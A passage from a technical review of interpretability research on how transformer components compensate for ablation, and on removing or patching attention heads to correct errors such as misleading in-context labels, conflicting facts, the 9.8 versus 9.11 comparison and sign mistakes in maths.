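| −1 (signal reversed) | −1.79 + 1.16 | −0.63 |

The measured contributions at the two ends were −2.87 and −0.51, so the line is a good approximation. The neuron contributes negatively to the right answer throughout, but someone who erased the core's signal and compared the neuron's contribution before and after would record 1.16 of "repair".

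The same slope works against repair by patching. A patch that restores the correct signal by moving the core from −1 back to 1 also increases this neuron's opposition by 2.3. The strength of such neurons varies greatly between models. The strongest counterweight in Llama has a slope of only −0.032.

The core could influence 81 of the units tested. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and they comprised 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven were flat and six narrowly missed the significance threshold. A unit counts as "fitting the law" here if its slope is reliably non-zero, even if the line explains little of its variation. For one Qwen unit that passed, the line explained just 7%.

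The better test of the line's shape used doses left out of the fit. Lines fitted at 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an R² (the share of variance explained) ranging from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama. Joining the neighbouring measurements with straight segments did better, with about a quarter as much weighted squared error. The response is smooth and nearly straight until the core is fully reversed, then levels off.

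The ratio of counterweights to relays probably doesn't generalize to other networks, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake". It is more informative that they could partly predict the strength of the coupling from the weights alone. Units whose input weights aligned better with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This suggests that the coupling is a property of the trained network, though the alignment correlated about equally well with each unit's contribution in the intact model.

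Ahmad and colleagues tested the law in GPT-2 small on heads that other researchers had already catalogued. They used two name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, as the core and examined ten heads in the two layers above. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. The negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times the next largest. Two of the documented backups, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no reliable response.

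The remaining head, 11.10, first contributed less and then more as the dose fell. It receives much of the core's signal through head 10.7. When the researchers controlled 10.7 together with the core, the response of 11.10 became nearly linear. An apparently irregular response can therefore come from a second module between the ablated one and the one under study.

### Where the accounts conflict

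Rushing and Nanda expected several mechanisms to explain how later layers respond, while Ahmad and colleagues claim one, but they disagree less about neurons than this suggests. An anti-erasure neuron that subtracts 0.7 of whatever a head adds is a counterweight, and under both accounts it is active before any ablation.

The figures for normalisation, around 30% in one paper and at most 4.5% in the other, measure different things. The 30% is a share of a head's direct effect after deletion, averaged over many heads. The 4.5% is the most that rescaling could explain of the change in three chosen neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Rescaling alone could not have produced those changes, because all three neurons went from opposing the right answer to supporting it at some dose, and multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. But Ahmad and colleagues swapped the core's value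 for the opposite one instead of deleting it. The swap need not shrink the stream, and they state that their limit does not carry over to deletion.

The dose scale might also explain some of the noise. If an experimenter replaces a neuron's activation with one from a random true or false statement, about half the replacements come from a statement with the same truth value and remove almost nothing, while the others reverse the signal. Mean ablation also gives erratic doses. For head 9.6 they centre on 0, but 40% of prompt pairs fall outside the range from −1 to 1, compared with 8% for head 9.9. Ordinary text has no matching opposite prompt from which to calculate a dose, so this explanation is untested on the data where Rushing and Nanda found the noise.

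The word "counterweight" describes the slope of a unit's response to the core's signal, not the size of its contribution. One Mistral unit has own = 0.302 and γ = −0.083, so it adds 0.219 to the right answer in the intact model and 0.302 once the core's signal is gone. Most people would call that unit a backup. Even the perfectly dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' invented model would count as a counterweight. It contributes 1 − q, where q is the strength of the main heads. If q could fall gradually from 1 to 0, the contribution would rise from exactly zero along a straight line with a slope of −1 in q.

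The law does exclude a unit that stays flat while the signal weakens and then jumps. Ahmad and colleagues accept that such units may exist elsewhere. Gong and colleagues measured gradual growth in GPT-2 small's backups, which fits a coupling that is always present better than a switch.

Layers also oppose each other when nothing is ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven open model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had just written. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The pattern develops during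 training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through and present by 21%.

This supports the idea of standing opposition in modern models, but it can't fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 has the best-documented backups and does not show the pattern. Patrawala and colleagues also compared entire layer outputs, most of which may be unrelated to the token being predicted.

### Compensation and model size

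If compensation were a fixed share of the damage, experimenters could correct for it. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that it shrinks sharply with model size on the name-completion task. They were studying compression, which can damage the heads that copy the right name, and wanted to know how much of that damage reaches the output. They split it up exactly:

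H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution to the margin that the damaged heads lose, and H is the fall in the margin that remains at the output. The other three terms, R, B and N, measure compensation. R comes from copy-suppression heads, such as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which normally push down the name about to be predicted and now push it down less. B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP blocks, and N is the effect of the final normalisation.

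The researchers removed enough name-copying heads from six Pythia models to make D about 0.8 in each, reducing the last head's output only partly where necessary. These are averages over 2,000 new prompts, in logits:

| Model | D | R | B | N | H | H as a share of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 | −8% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 | −28% |
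| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 | −4% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 54% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 68% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 68% |

In the three smaller models, compensation exceeded the loss, so the model favoured the right name slightly more after the damage than before. In the three larger ones, more than half of the loss remained. Among the smaller models, weaker suppression accounted for most of the compensation at 410M, but almost all of it came from other modules at 1B and 1.4B. Normalisation supplied between 3% and 18% of the compensation, less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate might suggest.

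These percentages give a rough idea of what repair by ablation would require. If later layers compensated in the same way on a wrong answer, the heads supporting the mistake in the 12B model would have to contribute about 1.5 times the size of the negative margin for their removal to correct it. In the three smaller models, removing them would not help at all. This is a large assumption, because Gupta and colleagues damaged heads that supported correct answers, and mistakes may depend on different modules.

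The larger models still have backups. At 12B, the net response of the other attention heads was only 0.07, yet when the researchers held the 34 most responsive heads at their original outputs, so that they could not react, the margin fell by a further 0.30. Many heads in the larger models may respond in conflicting directions and partly cancel out, though the researchers have not tested this. At 1B, by contrast, a single head supplied at least 90% of the positive response.

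The share of the damage that reached the output also grew with model size when Gupta and colleagues reduced the precision of the heads' weights instead of deleting their outputs. It rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest. In OPT, a model family from Meta, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

Evidence from another task points the other way. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating the five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of a model's benefit from seeing a random sequence a second time, depending on the model. The losses were smallest in two of the larger models, GPT-2 Medium (4.7%) and GPT-2 Large (3.6%). These small losses also seem to conflict with Rushing and Nanda's impression that little compensates for the removal of induction heads.

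The comparison is less controlled, however, because five heads are a tiny part of GPT-2 Large's 720 and may have contributed only a little to the task. Gupta and colleagues avoided that problem by matching the size of the damage. But they studied one task built from templates, so the decline with size may be specific to copying names.

### Removing heads one by one

Gupta and colleagues also removed the ten strongest name-copying heads of Pythia-410M one at a time. With each removal, the other modules contributed more and the copy-suppression heads suppressed the correct name less. By the tenth removal, the suppression had almost disappeared.

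Relief from suppression cannot exceed the amount of suppression in the intact model. That amount was about 1.1 logits, or a quarter of the margin, in the 410M model, but only 0.2 logits, or 5% of the margin, in the 12B model. This helps explain why the largest model recovers so little this way.

The two kinds of compensating heads also react to different inputs. In another experiment, the researchers hid the name-copying heads' output from only selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads still suppressed less, so they evidently respond to that output directly. The backup heads hardly reacted, or contributed slightly less, so they seem to respond to wider changes in the network. This agrees with what McDougall and colleagues found for most backup heads in GPT-2 small.

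Compensation for a removed module can be visible and still fail. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to copy a sentence hidden in a long document. They counted a head as retrieving if its strongest attention fell on the word in that sentence that the model was about to write. About 13 of the model's 1,024 heads were retrieving at a typical step, but the set kept changing, and 238 different heads retrieved at some point across the answers.

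When Lin and colleagues switched off more and more of the heads active at each step, other heads began to retrieve. After at least five removals, an average of between 4.5 and 7 of these other heads were among the 20 that retrieve most often in general. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero by the time 20 heads were off. Switching off a similar number of the generally most active heads did much less damage. A ranking based on average behaviour can therefore miss the heads that matter for a particular word, so an experimenter who tries only the top-ranked heads on a particular mistake may miss them.

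## Removing late attention heads after misleading examples or conflicting facts

Removing part of a model can also improve its answers. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) showed this in *Overthinking the Truth*, using prompts that gave a model up to 40 short texts with labels, such as news stories marked "Sports" or "Business", and then a new text to label. In the misleading prompts, every example was consistently mislabelled, so all the sports stories might be marked "Business". The models tended to copy this pattern. With 40 examples, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate after wrong labels than after right ones.

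### Late layers and late heads

Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the copying happens. This method converts the residual stream partway through the model directly into scores for the next token, which amounts to zeroing every later layer. In GPT-J, right and wrong examples led to similar accuracy in the early layers but sharply different accuracy from about layer 13 onwards. On all but one dataset, stopping after 16 of the 28 layers gave better answers to misleading prompts than running the whole model. The researchers call this overthinking, and they found it in ten other models too.

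They then zeroed only the attention heads, or only the MLP blocks, in the late layers. The figures below are average accuracies in per cent, corrected for a model's tendency to favour one label regardless of the text. Each has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Example labels | Full model | Late heads removed | Late MLP blocks removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | wrong | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
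| GPT-J | right | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | wrong | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | right | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | wrong | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | right | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

In GPT-J, removing the late heads recovered 10 points, while removing the late MLP blocks recovered almost nothing. The gain was smaller in GPT-2 XL and absent in GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three, so the evidence against late attention comes mainly from GPT-J. The repair is also very coarse, because it removed all 192 heads in GPT-J's late layers to produce a net gain equal to about 16% of the model's errors.

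### Five false induction heads

Halawi and colleagues suspected that a few of these heads did most of the copying. They looked for false induction heads, which attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new text and make those labels more likely. They scored every head by its attention:

score = attention to labels of same-class examples − (attention to all other labels) / (number of classes − 1)

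Suppose the new item is a vegetable and there are three classes. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of earlier vegetables and a total of 0.2 on the labels of the other two classes scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that attends equally to the labels of all three classes scores 0.

The researchers computed the scores on a toy task, sorting words into plants, sports and animals. They then zeroed the five highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads at once and tested the model on 14 other datasets. The gap between accuracy after right examples and accuracy after wrong ones shrank by 38.9% on average, while accuracy after right examples fell by only 1.3 points. Removing all 192 late heads narrowed the gap by about 40%, based on the averages in the table. The two percentages were averaged differently, but removing five heads evidently had much of the effect of removing the whole group.

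Removing five random heads barely helped. When only half the example labels were wrong, removing the selected heads closed 15% of the gap, while removing random heads widened it by 16.5%. Most of the random heads' average comes from one dataset where the gap widened by more than 200%, which makes the contrast less reliable. Halawi and colleagues also don't report matching the random heads to the selected ones by depth, so the random heads may have come from much earlier layers. Their check on what the heads write is stronger evidence. On the toy task, the five selected heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, this difference averaged −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

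About 60% of the gap remained. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they missed some of the responsible components, or that zeroing a head pushes the model into states it never normally enters. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) later lent some support to the first explanation by identifying two further groups of heads that help process false examples.

This study removed heads only in sets of 5, 15, 35 or 75, and on the toy task the larger sets helped more. The results therefore don't give a single-module repair rate. Dividing 38.9% by five wouldn't give one either, because heads that copy the same label may make up for the loss of any one of them.

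### One head and a false capital

A single false sentence in a prompt can cause a similar conflict. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) told models that "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. The models could answer from memory (Warsaw) or from the prompt (London). They paired each of 248 countries with every wrong capital, which gave nearly 63,000 prompts.

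They also tested heads individually. In Pythia-1.4B, they found that head 15.7 strongly promotes the remembered city, and they multiplied its output by −0.7. The share of answers naming the city in the text rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share naming the remembered city fell from 43% to 4%. If the model is meant to follow the text, changing this same head for every prompt repaired a net 81% of the failures.

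This is the best single-head result among the early studies, but it doesn't show what ablation would do. Ablation would multiply the head's output by zero, deleting it, whereas multiplying by −0.7 reverses the output so that it counts against the remembered city. The intervention also changed the model's phrasing, raising the share of answers that began with "The capital of" and the country's name from about 13% to 91%. Once the model has started to repeat the prompt's sentence, the false city is the natural way to finish it, so the head may affect copying as much as memory.

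The repair also worked mainly in one direction. Strengthening the same head raised remembered answers only from 43% to 50%, so it did little to recover the true capital. On questions about other subjects, such as which company makes a product, the original intervention reduced both kinds of answer and produced more invalid ones. Yu and colleagues found a second head, 11.11, with a similar effect on capitals, so even here changing either of two heads could switch the model's answer.

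### Pruning one head in twenty

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, used the capital-city task and removed many heads at once. Their method, PH3, ranks heads by how much they promote answers from memory or from the supplied text, then zeroes those that promote the unwanted source. To score a head's use of the text, the researchers measured its direct effect, much as Wang and colleagues did for the name movers. The researchers replaced the head's output with its output on a prompt that had a placeholder instead of the false city, and the score was the resulting shift in probability between the supplied and the remembered city.

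Each head is therefore tested individually, but only to rank the heads. The score doesn't show whether deleting a head would change the answer once later modules can respond to the deletion.

Jin and colleagues used 200 development prompts to choose how many heads to prune, usually 5%. That is 60 heads in GPT-2 XL, about 22 in GPT-J and about 51 in LLaMA2-7B. Across eight models, pruning heads that favoured the text raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%. The researchers had kept only questions that each model could answer correctly without the false sentence, so the gain represents restored answers, a net 87% of the failures. Pruning heads that favoured memory raised the share of answers taken from the text from 50.3% to 88.8%.

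The heads were selected using the capital-city prompts, and pruning them had mixed effects on other questions. When asked which continent a country is in, LLaMA2-7B answered from memory 90.5% of the time after pruning, up from 30.9%. LLaMA2-13B's rate rose only from 5.6% to 11.9%, while its answers that matched neither memory nor the text rose from 1% to 43%. Pruning OPT-1.3B was meant to favour the text, but on the same questions it reduced answers from the text from 80.8% to 44.1%, and more than half of all answers matched neither source.

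More pruning was not always better. Jin and colleagues also gave three models retrieved passages and measured how often the answers contained the correct information:

| Model | Unpruned | 1% of heads pruned | 3% pruned | 5% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 45.6 | 47.1 | 52.2 | 49.4 |
| GPT-J | 54.8 | 57.5 | 58.6 | 56.3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 51.4 | 53.5 | 55.4 | 54.0 |

Pruning 3% of the heads gained 4.8 points on average. The paper reports 6.2 points, but that figure includes the benefit of an added instruction to rely on the passages. Jin and colleagues did not measure how pruning affects the models' unrelated abilities, which they list as an open question. They also did not report answers after deleting a single head. Even the 1% setting removes 12 heads from GPT-2 XL, so PH3 gives no single-module rate either.

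### Removing conflict heads singly

In a later paper, *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) ran the missing test by zeroing individual heads in Gemma-2b, a small Google model. They compared a one-sentence falsehood about a capital with a persuasive paragraph making the same false claim. The paragraph misled the model much more, leaving the true capital with an average probability of only 0.03. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12. Removing the top three together raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although removing any one of the ten alone had helped.

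These are average probabilities, so they put an upper limit on the repair rate but don't determine it. If the average is 0.12, the true answer can reach a probability of 0.5 on at most 24% of prompts.

Removing the same head could also have opposite effects in the two settings. Of the four heads whose removal most increased the false city's probability after the one-sentence falsehood, two lowered it when removed after the persuasive paragraph. For head 9.3, the change went from +0.13 to −0.17. Removing a head that looks like a reliable target on one kind of conflict can therefore make another kind worse, which may partly explain why PH3 transfers unevenly. Heads may also be less specialised in newer models. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated a related study on Llama 3.1 8B and found heads much less specialised than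 those in the original study.

### Contradictory facts inside the model's memory

A model can also learn two incompatible facts, even when the prompt contains nothing false. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four open models on biographies of invented people. For 1,000 of the people, a second biography named a different university or employer. The models gave the two versions roughly equal probability.

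For each model, the researchers took the roughly 500 people for whom the model gave the answer from the second biography, and counted how often an intervention switched its answer to the one from the first biography. This is a yes-or-no repair rate, although neither answer is really wrong when the person is invented. The researchers repeated the experiment with real-world facts and altered versions of them.

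They compared three targets: the best single attention layer, 30 selected heads, and a filtered subset of those heads. For each prompt, they selected the 30 heads, from any layer, that most strongly promoted the unwanted answer. Filtering dropped heads that also strongly promoted the wanted answer, leaving 5 to 14 on average. The researchers either zeroed the heads' outputs or replaced them with those of the same heads in a twin model that had never seen the contradictory versions. The table gives the percentage of answers switched.

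| Model and facts | Best layer patched | 30 heads patched | Filtered heads patched | 30 heads zeroed | Filtered heads zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, invented | 21.4 | 68.1 | 66.5 | 64.6 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, invented | 61.9 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 43.2 | 84.0 |
| OPT-2.7B, invented | 66.5 | 97.8 | 99.4 | 47.6 | 99.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, invented | 58.6 | 92.1 | 79.9 | 42.5 | 81.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, real | 14.1 | 47.8 | 39.6 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
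| Llama-3.2-1B, real | 42.5 | 52.6 | 34.0 | 46.2 | 40.9 |
| OPT-2.7B, real | 30.3 | 61.1 | 46.6 | 51.6 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, real | 27.4 | 35.4 | 15.2 | 33.1 | 20.3 |

With invented people, removing fewer heads often worked much better. Zeroing all 30 in OPT-2.7B switched 47.6% of answers, while zeroing only the 14 or so that remained after filtering switched 99.4%. The rest had also been supporting the wanted answer. With real facts the advantage disappeared, perhaps because both answers had already appeared in many other contexts during the models' original training.

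Patching 30 heads beat patching the best layer in every case, even though a layer in these models contains a similar number of heads (25 to 32). This doesn't prove that individual heads are the better unit, because the 30 heads could span several layers, which Pham and colleagues acknowledge they did not control for, and were chosen separately for each prompt, while the layer stayed fixed. When they patched one fixed set of heads that ranked highly on at least half the prompts, the rate for invented people fell to 46.9% in Llama (27 heads) and 51.5% in Qwen (24 heads).

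On real facts, amplifying the heads that promoted the wanted answer generally worked better than removing the heads that promoted the competing one. In OPT-2.7B, amplifying a filtered set of heads switched 87.1% of answers, compared with 51.1% for zeroing. Patching randomly chosen heads on the real facts was consistently less effective than patching the same number of selected heads.

Pham and colleagues also patched only the five strongest heads within a layer. This switched 10.8% of answers about invented people in GPT-2 XL, 31.8% in Qwen, 44.9% in Llama and 49.4% in OPT. These rates are between half and three-quarters of those from patching the best whole layer, which suggests that a minority of a layer's heads can account for much of its effect. The study never patched or removed one head alone, so its results don't include a single-module rate.

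## The 9.8 versus 9.11 error and the heads of one layer

Patching or removing heads in bulk does not show how many heads a repair needs. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, looked for that number in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that sometimes judges 9.11 to be larger than 9.8. According to the paper, no single attention head repaired the mistake, nor did any set of seven, but any eight from a particular group of sixteen always did. This would be an unusually clear example of redundancy within a layer, but the evidence is limited.

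### One question in three formats

The question was always "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?", and only the text around it changed. In the plain format, "Answer:" followed the question, and the model was right in all 1,000 runs. In the question format, "Q:" came before the question and "A:" came after it, and the model was wrong in all 1,000 runs. For Meta's chat template, the paper gives an error rate of 95% in one place and 100% in another.

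When a model answers correctly in one prompt format but not in another, activations from the correct run can be patched into the failing one. Sandoval saved the outputs of layer 10's attention heads on the plain prompt and inserted them into runs on the question format. The model then answered correctly in all 1,000 runs. The reverse patch, from the failing run into the plain one, caused the error every time. Patching attention at layers 6 to 9 left the answer wrong or ambiguous, and patching it at layers 11 to 28 left the answer wrong.

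The paper is unclear about which quantity was patched, describing it sometimes as the attention output and sometimes as the attention weights, which determine how much each head reads from each token. If only the weights were copied, the heads would still read the failing run's information. The patch also matched tokens by position number, but the opening "Q:" shifts every later word, so activations from one word were copied onto another.

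This misalignment may explain a strange result elsewhere in the paper. When Sandoval copied a layer's complete activations rather than its attention alone, the model produced gibberish. Since later layers take input only from the residual stream, a full and properly aligned copy should reproduce the plain-format run. Sandoval instead concluded that the two formats use incompatible representations.

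Layer 10 has 32 heads, numbered 0 to 31. Sandoval patched subsets of the even-numbered heads and, separately, subsets of the odd-numbered ones.

| Patched at layer 10 | Reported repairs |
|---|---|
| One head | 0% |
| Seven or fewer even heads | 0% |
| Any eight even heads | 100% |
| All 16 even heads | 100% |
| Odd heads, from one to all 16 | 0% |
| All 32 heads | 100% |
| MLP block only | 0% |

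Sandoval ran each subset 50 times, or 100 times at the boundary between seven and eight heads. Another experiment varied the percentage of the attention pattern that was replaced. Replacing 50% or less never worked, and replacing 60% or more always did. Since the tests went up in steps of 10 percentage points, the threshold could be anywhere between 50% and 60%.

The paper contradicts itself on the single-head result. One caption gives every even head a 100% success rate when used alone, while the introduction says the repair needs all 32 heads. A 0% success rate for a single head is more likely, because it appears in the main results and agrees with the finding that the repair needs at least eight heads.

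### How equal contributions produce a jump

A sudden change from failure to success doesn't require anything sudden inside the model. Suppose the wrong answer leads by 7.5, and patching any one of sixteen heads adds 1 to the margin for the right answer. After patching k heads,

margin = k − 7.5

| Heads patched | Margin | Fractional recovery | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.5 | 0 | wrong |
| 1 | −6.5 | 0.06 | wrong |
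| 7 | −0.5 | 0.44 | wrong |
| 8 | +0.5 | 0.50 | right |
| 16 | +8.5 | 1 | right |

The eighth head adds no more than the first, and it changes the answer only because it pushes the margin between the correct and incorrect answers past zero. A yes-or-no score on one prompt would show the same jump if every head contributed equally, so the absence of intermediate success rates does not establish the "discrete computational modes" that Sandoval infers from it.

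Measuring the margin after each added head would distinguish the two explanations. The margin would follow a straight line if the heads contributed equally, whereas with a real switch it would stay flat and then jump. The paper reports only whether the answer was right. It does track the probability of the token "9" through the layers, but this can't separate the two answers because both "9.8" and "9.11" begin with that token.

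In this example, the single-module repair rate is zero even though all sixteen heads help, because the answer is correct only when at least eight of them work. Spoiling one head at a time from the working state wouldn't reveal them either, since one spoiled head leaves a margin of 7.5 and the answer becomes wrong only when nine are spoiled. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate a similar problem with logic gates. If a behaviour needs both of two components, patching in clean outputs one at a time finds neither. Patching in corrupted outputs one at a time also misses both components when either is enough to produce the behaviour.

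The reported pattern also requires the heads to contribute almost equally. Suppose that eight of them contribute 1.1 each and the other eight 0.9, keeping the total at 16. Seven of the stronger heads then add 7.7, which repairs the answer, while eight of the weaker ones add only 7.2, which does not. So a 10% difference from the average breaks the rule that any eight heads succeed and any seven fail. With this threshold and two groups of equal size, the rule holds only for differences up to about 6%.

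The simple model doesn't explain the 60% threshold. If replacing a percentage of the pattern means blending that share of the clean outputs into all sixteen heads, the margin is 16 × share − 7.5, which becomes positive at 47%. A 50% replacement should then succeed, but Sandoval found that it failed. The percentage might refer to something else, such as mixing attention weights, whose effect need not be proportional to the share replaced.

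Sandoval's explanation for why eight heads are needed uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks a layer's activity into thousands of features. On this account, the model needs five numerical features to be active, and each even head contributes to two or three of them. Eight heads would guarantee that all five are active, while seven would guarantee only four.

Counting rules this out, because any one even head covers at least two of the five features. One more head for each of the remaining features, at most three, would cover them all, so some sets of four heads should already succeed. The threshold could still hold if a feature needed the combined strength of several heads, but Sandoval explicitly rejects that explanation. The feature descriptions are also based on when the features were active, and Sandoval acknowledges that nobody tested their causal roles.

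### How many separate tests there were

The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% for the repair's success rate, based on the 1,000 runs. But Sandoval used greedy decoding, which always picks the top-scoring token, with a fixed random seed and one prompt at a time. Under those settings, rerunning a prompt repeats the same calculation, so the 1,000 runs amount to one observation. The interval does not measure how well the repair would work on other numbers or wordings.

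Sandoval tried five number pairs:

| Pair | Plain format | Question format | Repaired by patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | right | wrong | yes |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | unclear | wrong | no |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | right | right | nothing to repair |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | right | right | nothing to repair |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | right | right | nothing to repair |

The paper describes this as success on four of five pairs (80%), but only two pairs produced an error, and the patch repaired one of them. Sandoval suggests that the patch failed on the other because of how the model splits two-digit numbers into tokens. A simpler possibility is that the plain-format run did not produce a clear right answer for the patch to transfer.

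The model correctly compared 8.7 and 8.12, which have the same form as 9.8 and 9.11, so the mistake may depend on associations with the number 9.11. Sandoval describes earlier work that used an interpretability tool called Monitor to link the error to neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses. Suppressing those neurons reduced the error rate by 21%.

The claim about any eight even heads is also hard to reconcile with the amount of testing. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight heads from sixteen, and 65,535 non-empty subsets of the even heads. Testing every even and every odd subset 50 times, as the paper describes, would take about 6.6 million runs. The paper mentions 3,000 trials in its conclusion and reports a computing time of four to five hours on one graphics processor. At 50 runs per subset, 3,000 trials would cover at most 60 subsets. Sandoval presumably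 tested a sample, but the paper doesn't identify it.

Sandoval also tested other models for the error, but did not test the repair in them. The paper reports ten runs per model at temperature 0 and lists error rates such as 95%, 85% and 5%. Ten runs can only give multiples of 10%, so at least some of these figures must come from a different procedure.

### Whether heads divide by even and odd number

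Sandoval's most surprising claim is that even-numbered heads compare numbers while odd-numbered heads do other work, and that transformers in general may be organised this way. But a head's number has no built-in meaning, because reordering a layer's heads along with their weights leaves the sum of their outputs unchanged. Li and Shen (2026) explain this in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) makes the same point.

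Llama 3.1 complicates this slightly, because each block of four consecutive heads shares key and value weights, which could make neighbouring heads behave alike. But each block contains two even and two odd heads, and heads within a block can still be swapped without changing the model's output.

If exactly 16 of the 32 heads could help with the repair and training had placed them at random, the chance of their being the even-numbered ones would be about 1 in 600 million. Something must have produced the pattern, and an error in the code or the reporting seems at least as likely as an unknown principle of transformer design. Sandoval's tests don't show which explanation is right, because they patched even and odd heads separately. The only mixed set in the paper is all 32 heads, so a mix of four even and four odd heads might also have worked.

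There seems to be no published replication, and Sandoval tried the repair in only one model. The nearest independent evidence comes from *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), which studied how six open models answer prompts like "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" by patching individual heads between prompts with the two numbers swapped. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the predecessor of Sandoval's model, five of the ten most influential heads were even-numbered and five were odd-numbered, and none was in layer 10. In all four Qwen models, the most influential head was odd-numbered.

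The heads also contributed very unequally. In the Llama model, the strongest head recovered 23% of the difference between the two runs, the second 9% and the tenth 3%. The strongest head in any of the six models recovered 37% on four-digit numbers, which would usually be too little to change the answer if the two runs had equal and opposite margins. When Bhardia and colleagues instead added varying amounts of a relevant signal to one head's output in a Qwen model, the margin changed roughly in proportion, even where the answer flipped. This resembles the additive example more than a hard switch. But they used whole numbers that the models usually compared correctly, so they did not directly test the format error.

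NYU Tandon, Sandoval's university, publicised the even-and-odd claim in *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads* and wrongly presented the 60% replacement threshold as a 60% improvement in accuracy, a result the paper doesn't report. The notice also says the repair didn't affect overall performance, but the paper contains no general test of the repaired model.

### What the patched heads supplied

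The two-way patch is reasonable evidence that layer 10's attention affects the answer to this one prompt, but much weaker evidence that the heads compare numbers. As Heimersheim and Nanda emphasise, patching reveals components that respond to the difference between two prompts. Here both prompts contained the same two numbers but differed in format, so the patched heads may have carried information about the format while other parts of the model compared the numbers.

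Patching from a plain-format prompt about different numbers, such as 8.7 and 8.12, could test this. If that also repaired the error, the heads could not be supplying the result of comparing 9.8 with 9.11. Sandoval does not report this control.

A comparable control in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* showed that a head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was evidently carrying broad context from the prompt and not the instruction to add. Restoring the head's own output had repaired 82% of the damage from ablation on questions about adding and subtracting times, which suggested that the head might specify which operation to perform. Moving its output from an addition question into a subtraction question raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but using an output from another subtraction question raised it by 1.34.

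## Sign errors and other mathematics mistakes

Sandoval repaired one error in one model, while Agarwal and colleagues collected 1,528 errors from five open models (Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B). In every case the model had written a plus sign where it needed a minus, or the reverse, and then calculated correctly from the wrong sign. They removed larger and larger parts of each model to see what would correct the errors. Removing any one of the attention heads they tested corrected none, and removing a single MLP layer corrected very few. Removing up to five MLP layers at once changed the sign in at most about a fifth of errors.

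### One wrong sign in a long calculation

The first task was to find the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, a single number that the standard method builds from four terms with alternating signs. On one problem, Qwen got every product right but put a minus in front of the third term, where the pattern required a plus. The term should have contributed −120 and instead contributed +120, so the model answered 323 when the right answer was 83. The second task was integration by parts, a calculus method that uses the formula

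∫ u dv = uv − ∫ v du

Some problems need the formula several times, and each use puts a new minus sign inside the previous step.

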